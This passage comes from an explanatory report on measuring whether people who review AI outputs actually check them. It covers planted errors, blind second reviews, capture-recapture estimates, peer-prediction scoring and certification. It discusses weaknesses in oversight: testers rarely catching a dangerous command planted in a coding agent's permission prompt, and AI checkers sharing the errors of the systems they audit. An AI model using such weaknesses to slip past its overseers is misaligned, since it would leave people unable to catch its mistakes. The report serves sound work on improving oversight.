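| 0.7 | 93 images per screener | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

The average screener saw 345 projected images in half a year, and no screener saw the 728 required in the last half-year. The requirement rose because scores bunched near the top, which left little difference between screeners to measure. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have come to recognise the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of them each year. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

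They also compared TIP scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with better TIP scores did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item. For a typical screener, that would mean a detection rate of about 85% instead of about 79%. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another, so the larger study is important evidence that planted errors can measure how well people detect real ones.

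However, screeners found a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items, so a TIP score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real threats. TIP scores are better for comparing screeners, or for tracking one screener's improvement, than for estimating how many bombs would get through.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, investigated one reason for the difference. The computer sometimes places a threat at an odd angle to the objects around it, such as a tilted bomb in a tray where a belt and a laptop lie straight. They asked 83 screeners to examine 600 images from an airport's TIP system, each shown both with and without its threat. About one image in six had this fault, which raised the detection rate for those images by about 6.5 percentage points. Averaged over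 all images, it inflated the detection rate by only about one point.

Easy bags had a far larger effect. TIP puts many threats into nearly empty bags or trays, whereas a terrorist would probably choose a full bag. When the researchers left out the simplest images, the detection rate fell by about 10 points. An employer who worries only about whether planted errors look artificial could therefore miss the bigger problem that they may be too easy.

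TIP results can also show when attention fades. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a checkpoint study in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported a test of people who approve an AI agent's actions. The agent, Claude Code, is a coding agent that traditionally asks the user for permission before running a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

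Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous. Testers caught the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

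With so many testers, chance can't explain the low overall figure, whose 95% confidence interval is roughly 12% to 16%. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the result doesn't show how much testers differed. Every tester may have had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing the command, or one tester in seven may have read every prompt while the rest read none. A company would redesign the prompts in the first case and choose its approvers more carefully in the second.

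The decline during the session fits what psychologists know about fading attention and habituation, but it is weaker evidence than the total. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who clicked through quickly from the start. Unless the researchers chose the moment of the swap at random, some of the decline could be due to differences between the early and late groups.

The catch rate also comes without a false alarm rate. A tester who rejected 13.6% of all prompts at random would have caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Random rejection is an unlikely explanation if the testers behaved like ordinary users, who reject only 3% of permission prompts according to Anthropic. If so, the testers could tell dangerous commands from safe ones, but only slightly.

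The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer whose work was at stake. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were obviously dangerous. Both should have made the test easier than ordinary use. We can't tell which influence was stronger.

Anthropic used the result to support starting new sessions on several subscription plans in "auto mode" from 14 August. In this mode, the automated check replaces most permission prompts. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. It also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, so it had a commercial interest in finding that prompts protect people poorly. However, an outside vendor recorded the approvals, and users' behavior also suggests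 that prompts protect them poorly, since about a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off.

The low catch rate may not apply to other kinds of approval. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole task, so they don't approve everything they see, though they may just disagree with plans more often. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

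### Errors that reviewers recognise

If Anna can spot planted errors by some quirk, her score measures how well she spots the quirk. Suppose she recognises one planted draft in six on sight and catches half of the others. She will score 58%, although she finds only 50% of real errors. Details outside the text, such as a claim number out of sequence or an accident dated two years ago, could also reveal a planted draft. Colleagues could warn each other too.

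Reusing genuine AI mistakes avoids most clues in the text that an error was planted, and replacing the errors often makes memorising them pointless. Ghanem advises treating the test set as sensitive and rotating it. The company can also check whether reviewers recognise planted errors by comparing how often they catch new ones and ones that have been in use for months. A much higher catch rate for the old errors would suggest that reviewers have learned them.

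Yin and colleagues argue that planted drafts need not be perfectly disguised to motivate reviewers. As long as Anna thinks that a draft might be planted, she has a reason to check it, and she loses that reason only if she can identify the planted drafts before making any effort. This answers the objection for a bonus scheme, since a few recognisable drafts hardly weaken Anna's reason to read. It only partly answers it for a measurement, because each recognisable draft makes her look like a better reviewer than she is.

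### Errors that nobody thought to plant

A company can only plant errors it has thought of. Suppose Anna catches 90% of wrong amounts and 40% of misread exclusions. If the company plants equal numbers of each, she scores 65%. But if nine out of ten real errors are misread exclusions, she catches only 45% of real errors. The company can correct for this by weighting her results by how common each type is among real errors. The weights go out of date when an update to the AI system changes the mistakes it makes, and they can't account for a type of error nobody has noticed.

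The difficulty of the errors causes a similar problem. A company could get almost any catch rate it wanted by choosing easy errors, so a claim that its reviewers catch 95% of planted errors means little without a description of what they caught.

The best reply is to compare, from time to time, how often reviewers miss planted errors and real ones. Ghanem proposes dividing the share of the AI system's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors that the reviewer misses. Suppose experts recheck 2,000 ordinary drafts that Anna has reviewed and find 60 real errors, of which she missed 24, or 40%. If she misses only 20% of planted errors, the ratio is two, and the company should assume that about twice as many real errors escape as it would estimate from her test score. Ghanem's article is conceptual and reports no measurements of its own. Airports' covert tests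 serve much the same purpose but can also mislead. In 2015 the TSA concluded that one of its two covert testing programmes had probably produced pass rates higher than screeners' real performance.

### More errors than usual

Planting errors makes errors more common, which weakens the prevalence effect. If 0.5% of the AI system's drafts are wrong and the company replaces 3% of all drafts with planted errors, Anna's queue contains about seven times as many wrong drafts as before. Her measured catch rate may be higher than her catch rate before the test.

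Planting errors makes errors more common, which may raise the rate at which reviewers catch them. This is an advantage for an employer who plants errors all the time. Airports use threat image projection (TIP) partly to give screeners something to find, and the measured catch rate then reflects their normal working conditions. The effect is a serious problem for an employer who plants errors for a month, reports the result and stops, because the catch rate may fall unmeasured once errors are rare again.

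Planting fewer errors would disturb the work less but take longer. If errors were planted in 0.5% of drafts, wrong drafts would only become twice as common, but a handler who reviews 100 drafts a day would need 118 working days to see 59 planted errors. Anthropic's test went furthest in this direction, with one planted command per session. This barely changed what the testers saw, but it was too few to measure any individual tester's performance.

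Frequent planting also has a subtler drawback. In the 3% example, about six of every seven errors Anna finds are planted, and she might start to treat the job as a game against her employer. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it projected nothing. They recommend frequent covert tests with real objects so that screeners keep expecting real threats.

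### Misleading staff and endangering customers

Secret tests can damage trust between employers and staff. An employer can reduce the harm by telling reviewers that it plants errors, roughly how many, and what it does with the results, while keeping the individual errors secret. The airport screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues knew that TIP was monitoring them and learned at once whether each alarm was correct. Openness has little downside for the employer and may improve reviews, since a reviewer who expects planted errors has more reason to read.

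Reviewers have a stronger complaint if their employer punishes them based on too few results. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their threat image projection (TIP) scores. A reviewer who caught 20 of 30 planted errors could fairly object to a warning, because an equally able colleague might have caught 28. Until an employer has a few hundred results for each reviewer, it would do better to use the results for training and for judging the team.

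The most serious objection is that a planted error might be sent out and harm somebody. Suppose the company reviews 100,000 drafts a year, replaces 3,000 of them with planted errors, and its handlers approve 600 of those by mistake. If the software fails to withdraw one in 1,000 of these, there is roughly an even chance that a customer receives a deliberately wrong decision that year. If 1% of the AI system's own drafts are wrong, raising the handlers' catch rate by one percentage point would stop about ten real errors a year. On these figures, planting errors appears to prevent more wrong decisions than it causes, but customers may judge one deliberate error more harshly than ten that the company failed to notice.

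A better design changes only what the reviewer sees, which removes most of the risk. Anthropic altered only the words on the screen, and TIP alters only the picture of the bag, so neither test created anything dangerous that had to be withdrawn. An insurer can do the same by keeping the planted draft out of the system that sends letters and pays claims. It should also mark the draft in a register that reviewers can't see, so that nobody uses it to train an AI system or counts it in the company's statistics.

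This protection fails when reviewers act on an output before the software can step in. A doctor who believes a planted finding might telephone the patient within a minute, and one who accepts a planted "all clear" might send a sick patient home. For such decisions, a hospital can use old cases whose outcome it knows, but doctors may realise that the patient isn't in the building. The test then becomes more like an announced examination, which measures what people can find when they know they are being checked.

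## Second reviews and agreement between reviewers

Planted errors show how well a reviewer finds mistakes that somebody prepared. To learn how well Anna finds the AI system's own mistakes, her company can ask a colleague, Clara, to review some of the same drafts without knowing what Anna decided. This blind second review can uncover types of error that nobody thought to plant, without the risk of a deliberately wrong decision reaching a customer.

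### Rechecking a random sample

The company picks the drafts at random after Anna has decided on them, so she can't take extra care over the ones Clara will see. Clara gets the AI system's original draft, because Anna's corrections would reveal her verdict. If the two disagree, a third person who knows the subject decides who is right. Anna's catch rate is the share of confirmed errors found by Clara that Anna had also rejected.

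The method takes a lot of review time when errors are rare. If the AI error rate, p, is 1%, a sample of 1,000 drafts contains about 10 errors on average, but it could easily contain 5 or 15 by chance. Suppose there are ten, Clara finds them all, and Anna had caught eight of them. Anna's true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. At ten minutes a draft, Clara would need 21 working days to review the sample. To collect 59 errors, the smallest number that could certify a 95% catch rate, she would have to review about 5,900 drafts, which would take six months.

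Errors are no easier to find when the company rechecks only Anna's approvals, as American laboratories must do with some of the cervical slides they judge normal. If Anna catches 80% of the errors, 1,000 of her approvals contain about two. The company can find more errors per hour by rechecking suspicious drafts more often. It must still recheck some of the other drafts at random, and weight the results to account for the different rates of rechecking, or it will learn only how Anna handles drafts that look odd.

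### Hiding the first verdict

English breast screening provides a large natural comparison of blind and open second reviews. Two readers, usually radiologists, examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Some centres set the software to show the second reader only the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion, while others leave the opinion visible. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two arrangements in the records of 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that opinion and 69.8% if they couldn't.

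But when the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of women whether or not the first verdict was visible. This result is more relevant to reviews of AI outputs, because nearly all first verdicts there are approvals, and it suggests that seeing an approval may do less harm than seeing a rejection. In a Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite, however, blind double reading found 83% of cancers and open double reading 76%. The English centres chose whether to hide verdicts, so they may also have differed in other ways.

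A second reviewer can sign off without checking independently, as studies of hospital nurses show. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, describes observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks of medicines, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, calls double-checking "performative at best". One nurse said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today", and saw no point in repeating the whole check.

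### Estimating the errors that both reviewers missed

Even a blind second reviewer misses errors, so Clara's verdicts can't be assumed correct. If there is only one error in 100 drafts, the prevalence effect will make her miss a larger share of the errors, as it does Anna. But the overlap between the errors each reviewer finds gives an estimate of how many both missed. Polya (1976) proposed this in *Probabilities in Proofreading* for two people reading the same proofs. The method is called capture-recapture, after the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch.

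Suppose Anna finds 40 errors and Clara finds 30, and 24 errors are on both lists. Anna found 24 of Clara's 30, or 80%. If the errors Clara found are a fair sample of all errors, Anna's overall catch rate is also 80%. Her 40 errors are then 80% of the total, so there are 50 errors in all. The same reasoning gives Clara a catch rate of 24 out of 40, or 60%.

| | Clara found it | Clara missed it | Total |
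|---|---|---|---|
| Anna found it | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Anna missed it | 6 | 4 (estimated) | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

If two reviewers find *a* and *b* errors, with *c* in common, the estimated total is *ab/c*. Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* shows that the estimated number both missed is (*a* − *c*)(*b* − *c*)/*c*. Here that is 16 × 6 / 24, or 4.

The company still needs someone to confirm the errors. If the six that only Clara reported were false alarms, the estimated total would fall from 50 to 40, and Anna's catch rate would rise to 100%. The estimate of Anna's catch rate is also as imprecise as one from a test with 30 planted errors, because it is based on only the 30 errors that Clara found. And at p = 1%, they would each have to review about 5,000 drafts to encounter 50 errors.

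### Errors that are hard for everyone

The calculation assumes that the errors Clara finds are no easier for Anna to catch than the errors Clara misses. This is often false. Suppose the AI system made 100 errors. Fifty are wrong amounts, which Anna and Clara catch at the rates above, and 50 come from a change in the law that neither has heard of. Their counts are still 40, 30 and 24, so the estimate is still 50 errors with 4 missed by both. In fact they missed 54, and Anna's catch rate is 40% instead of 80%, but no one could tell this from their verdicts alone.

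If Anna specialises in amounts and Clara in exclusions, they will find few of the same errors, and the formula will instead overestimate the total. In practice, underestimation seems to be more common. Software engineers have used capture-recapture on inspections of documents and code since 1992, according to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that real inspections don't fully meet the assumptions, so the method underestimates the number of remaining faults. They propose correcting it with figures from past inspections. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, but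 few employers will pay four people to review the same draft.

Breast screening offers a rare chance to compare the estimate with later diagnoses. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) reports two blinded readers' verdicts on 5,577 women who had been screened before and were diagnosed with cancer by the end of their next screening, about three years later. Both readers wanted to recall 2,564 of the women, only the first wanted to recall 211, and only the second wanted to recall 338. From these counts, the formula predicts that both readers missed about 28 women, but there were 2,464 whom neither had wanted to recall.

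Most of that gap is not the readers' fault, because many of the tumours were found only at the next screening and may have been invisible or absent three years earlier. But at least 347 of the women whom neither reader recalled were diagnosed before that screening, and some of their tumours were probably visible. Capture-recapture estimates how many errors reviewers like these could find. An insurer that wants to know how many errors harm its customers also has to count those found later through complaints, appeals or an expert audit.

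### High agreement when errors are rare

When rejections are rare, employers can learn very little from the share of cases on which two reviewers agree, though they may prefer this simpler figure. Two reviewers who each reject 3% of drafts at random will agree on 94% of them, and two who approve everything will always agree. Quinn and colleagues found that the English readers agreed on 97.2% of women who had been screened before. Readers who recalled women at random, at the same rates, would have agreed on about 93%.

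A common remedy is Cohen's kappa, which divides the amount by which agreement exceeds chance by the maximum amount it could. The readers' kappa was about 62%. Quinn and colleagues advise against using kappa for screening because it depends heavily on how common positive verdicts are. Kappa was almost the same for first screenings, where readers agreed on only 93.6% of women.

Looking only at the rejections is more informative. When the first reader recalled a woman who had been screened before, the second independently recalled her 61% of the time, compared with about 4% for someone recalling at random. Among women who turned out to have cancer, the figure was 92%. Readers who weren't examining the images could not have picked out the same few women so often, so this is good evidence that the readers usually look. Agreement to recall a woman is also good evidence that both readers examined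 her images, but agreement to clear her shows almost nothing about whether they did.

### What double reading shows about attention

European screening programmes use a second reader mainly to find more cancers. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 Dutch screenings, in which the first reader found 616 cancers and the second found another 82. The second reader also recalled 530 women who did not have cancer. Over the next two years, another 162 cancers appeared. The first reader therefore found 88% of the cancers that either reader found, but only about 71% of all the cancers known after two years.

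Coolen and colleagues caution that radiologists may read differently when there is no second reader to catch their mistakes. If a company gives every draft to two people, each may rely on the other, and Anna's measured catch rate would then differ from her rate when she works alone. Rechecking a small secret sample avoids most of this problem, since Anna can't count on Clara to correct her.

Double-read mammograms also provide the best test so far of whether attention fades during real work. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts as they read mammograms from more than a million women. The share of cancers they found did not fall over the course of 200 cases read without a 20-minute break. Their time per woman fell from about 74 seconds to 55, and they recalled fewer healthy women. These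 results contrast sharply with Mackworth's clock test, probably in part because the experts set their own pace and chose when to rest. They were also highly trained and knew that a missed tumour could kill someone, so the findings may not hold for workers such as claims handlers.

### The Swedish trial of AI-supported reading

A large Swedish trial tested what happens when AI takes over part of this work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the full results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the system sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

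| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 of 420 (80.5%) | 262 of 355 (73.8%) |
| Cancers diagnosed in the following two years | 82 | 93 |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported group did better. Radiologists also did 44% less reading in the interim results, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The 12% drop in later cancers could be due to chance, but the trial did show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse on this measure. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the next two years, so many of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared after that or never caused symptoms.

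The trial compares two entire ways of working, so it can't show whether the radiologists paid more or less attention. The AI system pointed them to suspicious areas, and its sorting made cancer more common among the images that two people read, which should weaken the prevalence effect. Either could raise detection with no change in effort. To learn about attention, researchers would need to know how often radiologists found a cancer that the AI system had rated low-risk, and how often they dismissed its false marks. Most images also went to only one radiologist, so they lacked the second human verdict that could answer the question.

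Giving two readers the same AI advice can make their mistakes more alike. In an experiment on 758 examinations, half of them with cancer, double reading found 81% of the cancers without AI advice and 75% with it, according to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. With the advice, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it, and found 16 they had missed. They also correctly cleared 86% of healthy women, up from 67% without the advice, so much of the change may come from the radiologists being more reluctant to recall anyone.

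*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another design, used in the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI system's result. Images above a set risk score went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. A hospital that uses this design can learn something from each disagreement because no reader has copied another's result.

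### Scoring reviewers against each other

Each method so far needs someone to settle which verdicts are right. Peer prediction is meant to avoid this by scoring reviewers on how their answers relate to a colleague's. Rewarding agreement alone would fail, because Anna and Clara could always agree by giving the same answer whatever the output. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, subtract from the score the agreement that would have occurred anyway.

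Suppose Anna and Clara each enter "pay" or "refuse" for a set of claims, half of which the company should pay, and each is independently right 80% of the time. They agree on the same claim 68% of the time, because both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. The company then compares Anna's answer on one claim with Clara's answer on a different claim. Those answers match half of the time by chance. The score is the difference between the two rates, 18 percentage points. If both reviewers always enter "pay", they match 100% of the time in both comparisons and score zero.

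Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and answering honestly gives everyone the highest score. Their proof assumes that a person who makes no effort does no better than a coin flip. That assumption no longer holds when a reviewer can get a good answer from AI without effort. The table adds an AI system that is right 90% of the time and recommends payment for half of the claims.

| What Anna and Clara do | Agree on the same claim | Agree on different claims | Score |
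|---|---|---|---|
| Both examine the claims | 68% | 50% | 18 points |
| Both always enter "pay" | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Anna copies the AI system, Clara examines | 74% | 50% | 24 points |
| Both copy the AI system | 100% | 50% | 50 points |

Two reviewers who both copy the AI agree perfectly and get by far the best score. They don't need to conspire, because one gains by copying even while the other is still reviewing honestly.

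Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, had already proved a general version of this for reviewers without AI. Their example was students who grade each other's essays and can agree on a mark by glancing at the length or the grammar. If reviewers can see a signal that takes so little effort to check, no payment scheme based only on their answers, without prior knowledge of how those answers should vary, can guarantee that honest work pays best. Gao and colleagues also compared two ways of paying reviewers when a trusted expert checks some of the answers. The company can score the unchecked answers by peer prediction, or it can pay a flat amount for them. The flat payment needed fewer expert checks to make honesty the best choice, so they conclude that adding peer prediction makes things worse.

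*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fix. The company compares Anna and Clara only on claims for which the AI system gave the same answer. If both copy the system, they agree as often on two different claims as on the same claim, so they now score zero. If both do the work, they score about 6 points, all because they tend to agree on the claims the system got wrong. That score falls below 1 point if the system is right 99% of the time, so this form of agreement-based pay also fails as AI improves.

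The repair works best when the company knows which AI system people copied. An insurer knows what its own system recommended, but Anna and Clara could both consult another chatbot. Zhang and colleagues tested two sets of human judgements and five kinds of language model, and found that the AI models' answers usually stayed correlated with one another even after this adjustment. They conclude that the method can expose people who simply copy or guess, but that catching cleverer strategies may require checking many answers against the truth. The cheaters in their tests were simulated.

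### A second AI system as the checker

A company could replace Clara with a second AI system, which never gets bored and costs little per draft. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, an automated check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did. But an AI checker may make the same mistakes as the system it checks.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims. They call it false agreement when both models accept a false claim. If the two models accept shares m₁ and m₂ of the false claims, and the correlation between their mistakes is *r*, the rate of false agreement is m₁m₂ + *r*√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)). Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept 4% of them. With a correlation of 0.25, which the researchers found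 for the models' written answers, both would accept 8%.

In tests of 15 models, both models in a pair accepted an average of 13.3% of false claims for written answers. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. That share would be much lower for a company whose AI system is wrong 3% of the time, because false claims were far more common in the tests. But the models judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that mistakes may be more closely related when one model judges what another wrote.

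Buying the checker from a different company does little to reduce false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues also read the models' verdicts from their internal activity instead of their text. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the internal activity, false agreement rose slightly. Under the formula, accuracy matters more than correlation. In the example with 20% misses, lowering the correlation from 0.25 to 0.15 would reduce false agreement from 8% to 6.4%, whereas halving each model's miss rate would reduce it to about 3.3%.

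More accurate models also tend to make more similar mistakes, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of tests, a model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the two have no publicly stated link. Adding more checkers therefore brings diminishing returns. Gorbett and colleagues cite work by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. Training a checker with rewards can also bring back the incentive problem. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) model the incentives and find that an AI auditor gains less from checking as the system it audits improves.

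Some shared mistakes are detectable without knowing the right answers. A company can ask both models whether a claim falls within the policy and, separately, whether it falls outside it. If both models say yes to both questions, both are wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues used this method, with pairs of opposite statements, to put a minimum on false agreement. But the check misses consistent errors, such as when both models say that an excluded claim is covered and deny that it is excluded. To find those errors, the company still needs a person to read the policy without first seeing either model's conclusion.

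## Certifying the people who review

Employers can use planted errors and second reviews to check how well their reviewers work, but patients and customers rarely see the results. They might trust an approval more if the reviewer held a certificate, as passengers trust a licensed pilot. Employers may want certificates too, since the EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to appoint competent overseers. A certificate's value as evidence about a reviewer depends on what the reviewer did to earn it and how recently.

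### Knowledge, skill and performance

An examination tests knowledge, so a claims handler might answer questions about typical AI mistakes, automation bias and the company's policies. A proficiency test measures skill by having the handler look for errors in a set of drafts where the errors are already known. To certify continuing performance, an employer has to keep testing reviewers without warning during their ordinary work, for example by planting errors.

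| Basis of the certificate | What it shows about the holder | Could Ben earn it and then stop reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Knows the rules and the typical errors | Yes |
| Announced proficiency test | Can find errors when trying | Yes |
| Repeated unannounced tests | Usually finds errors at work | Only until his next results come in |

Only unannounced tests measure engagement, but their results also depend on skill. An announced test with similar errors helps separate the two. If Ben finds 90% of the errors in the announced test but only 50% of those in his daily queue, he has the skill to do much better, so the difference must come from less attention or worse conditions, such as less time for each draft.

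### The American test for cervical smears

The United States has tried to certify the laboratory staff who read cervical smears, or Pap tests, work that closely resembles the review of AI outputs. They examine a sample of cells under a microscope for early signs of cancer. Most slides are normal, and a report of "negative" looks the same whether or not the reader examined the slide properly.

*Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) describes a 1987 *Wall Street Journal* report on "Pap mills", laboratories that gave the staff who read Pap smears an incentive to rush. The following year Congress passed a law that called for regular tests, some unannounced, of each person who read the smears. Nationwide testing began only in 2005, partly because organisers struggled to collect enough suitable slides.

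Current US federal regulations (eCFR) require each reader to take a test every year. The test has ten slides, a two-hour limit and a pass mark of 90%. According to CAP Today's *Cytology PT*, each set includes at least one slide from each of four categories: unsatisfactory, negative, low-grade abnormality, and high-grade abnormality or cancer. Some wrong answers earn partial credit. But a reader who calls a high-grade abnormality or a cancer negative loses the ten points for that slide and five more, and therefore fails, because the highest possible score is then 85.

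Readers who fail face increasingly strict consequences:

- After one failure, they can keep working but must take another ten-slide test within 45 days.
- After a second failure, they need extra training, and the laboratory must re-examine every smear they read until they pass a 20-slide test.
- After a third failure, they must stop reading smears until they have completed 35 hours of training and passed another 20-slide test.

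In 2005, 33% of pathologists who screened slides without a technician's help failed the proficiency test on their first attempt. By 2007 the figure was 11%, according to *Proposals to Improve Cytology Proficiency Testing* (2009), a fact sheet from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which regulates laboratories. These pathologists may have become better at reading smears, they may have got used to the test, or the weakest may have stopped screening.

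### How much ten slides can show

A ten-slide test often misjudges people. If we ignore partial credit and the automatic failure, and count nine correct answers as a pass, someone who reads 95% of slides correctly would fail about 9% of the time, and someone who reads only 80% correctly would pass about 38% of the time.

In 2009 CMS proposed doubling the test to 20 slides and holding it every two years, with the pass mark kept at 90%. By the same simplified calculation, the weaker reader's chance of passing would have fallen to 21%, while the better reader's chance of failing would have changed little, at 8%. *In mandated cytology PT, fatal flaws remain* (Lane, 2011) reports that CMS withdrew the proposal in 2011. Most of the comments CMS had received asked it to replace the test with a continuing education programme, but CMS said the law did not allow this.

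Professional bodies opposed the cytology proficiency test from the start of nationwide testing. In 2005 the House of Representatives passed a bill to suspend it for a year, after failure rates ranged from 9% to 41% across groups, according to California Healthline's *Bill Seeks Moratorium on Pap Test Proficiency Exams for Providers*. *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* (Birdsong, Howell and colleagues, 2006) sets out the objections of a consortium of these bodies.

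Their best objection is that slides with the same official answer can differ greatly in difficulty. In one workshop, 67% of participants gave the official answer for one low-grade slide, but 92% and 94% did for two others. A reader could therefore fail because they were given a harder set. Agreement among a few experts doesn't ensure that a slide is a fair test. In another programme, three experts had agreed on the answer to each slide, yet 32% of the conventional low-grade smears failed when the organisers checked whether ordinary readers interpreted them consistently. An employer that uses wrong drafts to test people who review AI outputs should likewise try the drafts on several competent people first.

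Birdsong and colleagues also wanted to test laboratories rather than individuals, because readers who are unsure about a slide can usually ask a colleague. But in *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* (2009), the full text of the proposed reform, CMS notes that individual tests in Maryland had revealed people and groups with high failure rates that laboratory scores would probably have hidden.

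In a study that CMS describes, a contractor re-examined 500 slides that each of 85 readers had already reported, and compared the results with the readers' scores on a ten-slide test. The correlation was moderate, so the test measures something that matters at work, but not well enough to settle whether a particular reader is competent. The study is the best evidence against the view of the College of American Pathologists, which maintained that the test fails to measure competence.

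### Rescreening and daily limits

In addition to the yearly test, the American rules require a second person to re-examine at least 10% of the cases that a reader judged negative, before the laboratory reports the results. The eCFR requires a random selection that includes some patients with a higher risk of cervical cancer.

Rescreening 10% of negative cases prevents few mistakes. Suppose a reader examines 17,600 slides a year, 2% of them are abnormal, and she finds 90% of those. She reports about 35 abnormal slides as negative, and a random tenth of her negatives will include only three or four of them. Rescreening is more useful for measuring her work. If a colleague with the same workload finds only half of the abnormal slides, a tenth of that colleague's negatives will include about 18 misses. Even if the rescreener overlooks some of them, a laboratory should notice the difference within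 a year. But the rescreener usually knows that the first reader saw nothing wrong, and expects nearly every slide to be normal.

When a patient turns out to have cancer or a high-grade abnormality, the laboratory must also recheck all her negative smears from the previous five years. These slides are much more likely to contain a missed abnormality than slides chosen at random. When an insurer discovers a serious mistake in one decision about a customer, it could similarly recheck its earlier decisions about that customer.

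Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and examining that many must take at least an eight-hour working day, which leaves nearly five minutes for each slide. Under the rules, this is an absolute maximum and not a target. A supervisor sets a personal limit for each reader, based partly on the rescreening results, and reviews it at least every six months. The Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, published proposed standards in August 2026 that include a limit of 80 gynaecological slides a day.

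A daily limit can't make anyone look carefully, but it does prevent the most extreme rubber-stamping. A reviewer limited to 100 decisions a day could sign at most 4,000 in 40 working days, about 3% of the 121,000 denials on the Cigna doctor's scorecard.

### Why people perform differently in a test

The law requires tests to take place under normal working conditions as far as practicable. In 1993 two consumer groups sued the government because the test gave readers two hours for ten slides, or five slides an hour, while the daily maximum works out to 12.5 an hour. A court agreed in 1995, and the government proposed cutting the test to 45 minutes. Nearly all of the roughly 760 comments it received opposed the change. After an appeal court gave it the chance to justify the original rule, the government kept the two hours.

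CMS lists the government's reasons for allowing more time on the test: many readers examine fewer than 100 slides a day, the test contains more abnormal slides, which take longer to read, and the stains and answer forms may be unfamiliar. These reasons are fair, but they also explain why a test result may not match a reader's everyday performance.

Some differences between a test and everyday work make the test easier. Readers have more time, and they expect abnormal slides, which reduces the prevalence effect. They also know that someone will check every answer, so even those who normally skim have a strong reason to concentrate. Other differences make the test harder, such as stress, unfamiliar material and the lack of a colleague to consult. The gap between a reader's test score and everyday catch rate therefore reflects more than extra effort. An announced test also can't show how much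 effort a reader makes on an ordinary day, because the announcement changes that effort.

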